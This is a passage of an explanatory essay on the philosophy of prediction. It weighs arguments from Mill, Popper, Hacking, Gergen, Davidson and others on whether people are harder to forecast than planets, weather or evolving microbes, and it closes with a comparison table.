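In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the difference is one of degree. He wrote that any facts can be the subject of a science if they follow one another according to constant laws, even undiscovered ones. He held that people's thoughts and actions have causes and follow such laws, so there can be a science of human nature, although it may never be exact.

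Mill's model for the science of human nature was the study of tides. The Sun and Moon cause most of a tide, and scientists can calculate their effect for any coast. But the sea bed, the shoreline and the wind also affect the tide, so high water is often a little higher or earlier than calculated. Astronomy had once been inexact in the same way, until astronomers accounted for the small disturbances in the planets' motions as well as their general course.

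The main causes of human behaviour are those that affect everyone or a whole nation, and Mill thought they were enough to predict what most people will do. Predicting one person is much harder, because a forecaster would need to know the person's future circumstances and their character, and everything that has ever happened to them has helped to form that character. Mill wrote that even if we could calculate a character as we calculate an orbit, "the data are never all given".

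The comparison works less well for the minor causes. A harbour's sea bed changes slowly, so a harbourmaster can record how far the tides depart from the calculation and use the same correction for years. The minor causes of a child's school grades, such as a helpful neighbour or a games console, may be gone by next term. Mill could reply that behaviour changes while the laws behind it stay constant, just as the commuter's aims stayed the same when the city introduced the bridge toll. That may be true, but it is hard to test unless someone can say what those laws are.

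Mill thought researchers should derive their rough generalisations from deeper laws, so they would know where the generalisations stop holding and could predict what would happen in new circumstances. Lucas wanted parameters that stay the same when policy changes, for much the same reason.

### Adaptation without minds

Planets are unusually easy to predict for physical systems. Earthquakes and storms are physical too, but they are harder to predict. Some biological systems also adapt, as people do. When a doctor treats an infection with an antibiotic, most of the bacteria die, but any with a resistant mutation survive and multiply. If this happens often enough, the drug stops working, and old records of its success become misleading. After an infection, the immune system keeps cells that recognise the germ, so it usually responds faster the next time.

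These examples suggest that the important boundary may lie between living and non-living things. In *More complex complexity*, Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues draw one boundary there and another between people and other living things. They start from the idea of a computationally irreducible system, where a forecaster has no shortcut to a future state and has to work through every state in between. An orbit around a single star does have a shortcut, so one formula gave the length of all Mars's later laps.

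Forecasters can still predict an irreducible system if they give up detail. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, far too many to follow. But if we seal the air in a rigid bottle and heat it from 20°C to 50°C, we can predict that its pressure will rise by about 10%. This prediction leaves out the positions of individual molecules, which few people want to know.

Beckage and colleagues argue that forecasters must give up more detail for living systems than for physical ones, and more still for human societies:

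- **Physical systems** have fixed rules and a fixed set of possible states.
- **Living systems** change their own rules and possible states as they evolve. Feathers, for example, may have kept dinosaurs warm before any animal used them to fly. Members of one species also differ, so the rules vary between individuals.
- **Human societies** change in these ways too, and people also imagine new possibilities and create them. Once engineers had built the internet, others could invent social networks and cloud computing.

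This ranking is plausible, but Beckage and colleagues argue for it without measuring how much detail is lost in each case. How long a summary stays valid also matters as much as how much detail it leaves out. Totals for large groups of people, such as turnout in a large city, can be almost as predictable as a gas if people decide independently. But a close race can make a turnout forecast badly wrong, whereas heating the gas doesn't change the gas law.

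The rules themselves change only when we describe a system in terms of organisms, genes or habits. Bacteria and people consist of atoms, and the rules for atoms stay fixed. The distinction between fixed and changing rules still matters in practice, because nobody can forecast a bacterium atom by atom, let alone a person. But it depends on which descriptions forecasters can use, and doesn't show that living things escape the laws of physics.

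Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* goes further, claiming that for some systems we can't even give probabilities. We can say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads because we can list both outcomes, but no one could have listed in advance every function that a fish's lung might evolve to serve. In many species it became a swim bladder, an organ that controls buoyancy. New products are unpredictable for the same reason, according to the article.

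A forecaster can partly get round this by treating everything unlisted as one outcome, "something new". The researchers who tracked Danish students' phones, for example, could estimate, without naming the places, how often students went somewhere new. This helps a forecaster allow for surprises, but not prepare for any particular one.

### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that history is unpredictable in principle. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the version from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which begins:

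1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of human history.

Popper thought Karl Marx had tried to provide a theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and concluded that no such theory is possible. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population.

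The second premise seems obvious, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper held that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He also denied that eclipses are typical of what science can predict. Astronomers can forecast them because the Solar System is isolated and repetitive, and human history is neither.

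Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then we don't know it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they will fail to answer some exam questions because no one can know the answers they don't know.

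The objection refutes Popper's claim to have a purely logical proof, but even according to the article, unforeseen discoveries will probably keep affecting history. Forecasting the next century is almost as hard if such discoveries are very likely as if they are certain. A more serious problem for Popper's argument is that people can foresee some developments without knowing the details. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. Popper also accepted that his argument allows limited social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions.

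Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to a society's predictions about itself. An outside observer who had already made our next century's discoveries could forecast them without contradiction. Physical forecasts can also be uncertain because of future discoveries. The Earth's temperature in 2100, for example, depends partly on energy technologies that nobody has yet invented. New knowledge matters much less over short periods, and it rarely makes a forecast of how many people will travel by rail tomorrow wrong.

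### Hacking's moving targets

A discovery can also change the people it describes. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect, and used multiple personality disorder as an example. People who received the diagnosis tended to grow into the description, but they also changed in ways of their own, and psychiatrists then had to revise the description. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, reconstructs Hacking's argument:

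1. People are aware of how others classify them, and they change in response.
2. Scientific classifications therefore change the experiences and behaviour of the people they describe.
3. Scientists must revise the classifications to keep up with these changes.
4. Therefore, the kinds of people that scientists study are inherently unstable.

Hacking contrasted these "moving targets" with the objects of natural science, such as electrons, which behave the same whatever physicists call them. If he was right, no classification of people could support reliable predictions for long.

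Tsou accepts the first two steps but points out that the third doesn't follow. An HIV diagnosis can transform someone's life, yet doctors don't have to redefine HIV as a result, and they can still predict how patients will respond to antiretroviral drugs. A classification needs revising only if many of the people it covers change in the same way, and by enough to make the old criteria wrong.

Depression is an intermediate case. A large international study published in 1983 found a core of symptoms common to different countries, including sadness and lack of energy. But other research has found that people in China more often report headaches and dizziness, while people in Western countries more often report guilt. Symptoms of schizophrenia vary less between cultures, and Tsou thinks this is because biology determines them more directly.

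Most of Tsou's examples of stable prediction concern bodies. We can know how a drug will affect HIV without knowing whether a patient will take it regularly or tell a partner about the diagnosis. Hacking's conclusion is too general, but it remains plausible for groups of people whose behaviour depends on how they see themselves. Laimann (2017), in *Capricious kinds*, suggests that members of such groups behave in unexpected ways, although the groups are not especially unstable. A biological condition and a social status are often mixed together, which makes it hard to tell what will stay the same.

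Classification can also change things that are unaware of it. After governments made marijuana illegal, growers hid their plants and bred much stronger varieties. Botanists had to account for the new varieties, and some now recognise several species of cannabis where most recognise one. The obvious reply is that the growers, not the plants, responded to the law. Unlike a plant, a person who hears a diagnosis can change in response without anyone else doing anything.

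### Is social psychology a kind of history?

In *Social Psychology As History*, Kenneth Gergen (1973) made a similar argument about social psychology as a whole. People learn about psychologists' theories and may change their behaviour as a result. The theories also rest on habits and attitudes that people acquire from their culture, and these change as the culture does. Gergen concluded that social psychologists mostly record the patterns of their own time. He pointed out, for example, that the characteristics that predicted who would protest against the Vietnam War early on were very different from those that predicted it later. Cronbach also worried that findings would stop holding over time.

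Barry Schlenker replied in 1974 that Gergen was looking at the wrong level. Berg (1979), in *Crisis or Quandary in Social Psychology*, reports Schlenker's examples of patterns that persist beneath the changes, such as people comparing themselves with others and weighing what they give in a relationship against what they get. Schlenker thought a general theory could also include historical circumstances as conditions, so that it predicts different behaviour in different circumstances. Whether people have heard of the theory could even be one of those conditions.

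Gergen answered that such regularities are too abstract to predict anything. We can know that people compare themselves with others without knowing whom a particular employee will choose for comparison, or whether the employee will then ask for a pay rise or resign. Gergen (1976) also argued, in *Social Psychology, Science And History*, that a theory becomes untestable if its defenders keep adding conditions.

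Berg shows how this could happen with an invented example. In 1965, psychologists find that educated people are less authoritarian, but in 1985 they no longer find the link. They could say that education reduces authoritarianism under the conditions of 1965 but not under those of 1985. But the 1965 result might have been a mistake, and anyone could defend any failed finding by saying that conditions had changed.

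Researchers can avoid this by stating the conditions before they see the results. The growth mindset researchers named two moderators in advance. The Kenyan phone experiment went further because its conditional law was numerical, a formula for how people respond to a reward. The error forecast from that formula was close to the actual error for one scoring rule but far too high for the other.

No collection of evidence could settle the dispute completely. Berg notes that any lasting patterns psychologists find might still change one day, and that there might still be order beneath any change they see. Hume's argument implies that the same is true of gravity. Gravity differs in that its law is both lasting and precise. So far, the regularities that Schlenker could offer as lasting are vague, and the precise findings of social psychology often depend on time and place.

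### Davidson on strict laws

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that psychology could never have precise laws like those of physics. *Mental Events* (1970) starts from three principles:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes. A decision to catch a train, for example, makes someone's legs move.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law, meaning one without exceptions, covers them both.
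3. No strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events when we describe them in mental terms, such as beliefs and decisions.

These claims seem to conflict, since the first two imply that a strict law covers the decision. Davidson's solution was that the decision is also a physical event, and the law covers it under its physical description. A decision is therefore part of the physical world, but no strict law links decisions, described as decisions, to brain states.

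The third principle depends on how we find out what people think. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work on a dry morning. She may expect rain, or she may be returning it to a colleague. We choose the explanation that makes the best sense of everything else she says and does, assuming that she is mostly reasonable. If we later learn that she never listens to weather forecasts, we may have to change several conclusions about her at once. Physicists don't have to assume that electrons are reasonable. Davidson thought that exact laws could not connect descriptions of thoughts with physical descriptions, because their standards are so different.

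Geologists and biologists rarely have laws without exceptions either, so psychology's lack of them doesn't by itself set minds apart from physical systems. Scientific American uses Davidson's idea to describe the evolution of the swim bladder, whose causes we can trace only afterwards. Davidson replied that a physical science can in principle remove its exceptions by adding more physical detail, but that adding more detail about beliefs and desires will never make psychology exact.

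If Davidson was right, psychological and physical laws differ in kind, but forecasts of people need not be poor. He accepted that rough generalisations about minds can be useful, such as that people who intend to have a child are more likely to have one. His argument implies that such forecasts will have exceptions, but not whether they will occur in one case in ten or one in a million.

### Jensen's atoms and people

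Pablo Jensen, a physicist who spent 15 years applying the tools of theoretical physics to society, came to doubt that the method could predict much. In CNRS News' *Why Society Cannot Be Modeled* (2018), he explains that chemists can rely on atoms staying the same because a chemical reaction rearranges only the outer electrons. Breaking the nucleus would take roughly a million times as much energy, so a carbon atom is still carbon after any number of reactions. Jensen thinks people have nothing as stable as the nucleus. What we do and whom we meet change us, and we may do one thing today and the opposite tomorrow.

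Epstein found that people have something fairly stable beneath their varying behaviour. But the stable and changing parts are much less separate in a person than in an atom, because personality itself changes a great deal over 50 years. This suggests that the difference between people and physical systems is one of degree, though a very large one.

Jensen also criticises a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which simulated residents all prefer mixed neighbourhoods but end up segregated. The model shows that we can't infer what individuals want from the pattern they produce together. Jensen and colleagues later found that segregation disappears if a very small proportion of residents care about everyone's well-being instead of only their own. Some writers had concluded from Schelling's model that segregation was unavoidable.

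Other models based on physics have done better. *The Physical Modelling of Human Social Systems* (Ball, 2004) describes simulated pedestrians who have only a destination, a preferred speed and a tendency to avoid collisions. When two groups walk towards each other along a corridor, they sort themselves into streams, much as real crowds do. If a crowd tries to leave a room too fast through a single door, people jam together and get out more slowly. Designers can use such results to plan safer buildings without knowing the pedestrians' personalities.

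These successes involve situations that have strong physical constraints and last a few minutes, so people's aims have little time to change. Ball also agrees with the economist Herbert Simon that the social sciences are the hardest sciences, partly because their rules can change over time. Jensen accepts that people could become more predictable. A government that tracked its citizens and rewarded approved behaviour would probably make them easier to predict, just as a trained circus tiger is easier to predict than a wild one. CNRS News quotes him as unwilling to help tame "the human tiger" without its consent.

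### A planet, the weather, a microbe and a person

The table compares four systems on the points that matter most for prediction. The microbe is a bacterium evolving in a patient taking antibiotics.

| | Planet | Weather | Evolving microbe | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same law apply to every unit? | Yes | Yes | Partly: the chemistry is shared, but strains differ | Partly: the biology is shared, but habits and aims differ |
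| Do the constants stay fixed? | Yes, very nearly | Yes | No: mutation and selection change how well a drug works | No: learning, ageing and culture change how people respond |
| Are there few relevant quantities? | Yes: six numbers for each planet, plus the masses | No: wind, heat and moisture vary from place to place | A few in a laboratory flask, many in a patient | Many, and often unknown |
| Does it respond to its environment? | Its motion changes, but the rule doesn't | Its state changes, but the rule doesn't | Yes, mostly over generations | Yes, sometimes within minutes |
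| Does it respond to a forecast? | No | No | Only through what people do with the forecast | Yes, if the person hears it and cares |

On the first four points, people differ from physical systems in degree. The weather follows fixed laws but has too many relevant quantities to measure. The microbe's responses change over time, even though it has no beliefs. A person combines these difficulties and usually adapts faster. The microbe is also easier to predict in a flask, where a biologist controls its food and temperature, than in a patient, just as a pedestrian is easier to predict in a corridor than over a lifetime.

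The best candidate for a difference in kind is that people can respond to a forecast itself. If a doctor forecasts that a drug will kill an infection, the patient may relax and skip doses. The forecast can affect the bacteria only by changing whether the patient takes the drug.

But even this difference doesn't require a mind or an exemption from physical law. A one-line computer program could read a forecast of its own output, either 0 or 1, and print the other number. Every forecast it received would be wrong, although the computer running it obeys the same laws as a planet. An observer who kept the forecast secret could predict the program perfectly. People range between this program and the planet. Scriven's avoider always does the opposite of the forecast, most commuters change their plans only if a forecast affects their journey, and the compulsive gambler goes back to the casino whatever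 anyone predicts.
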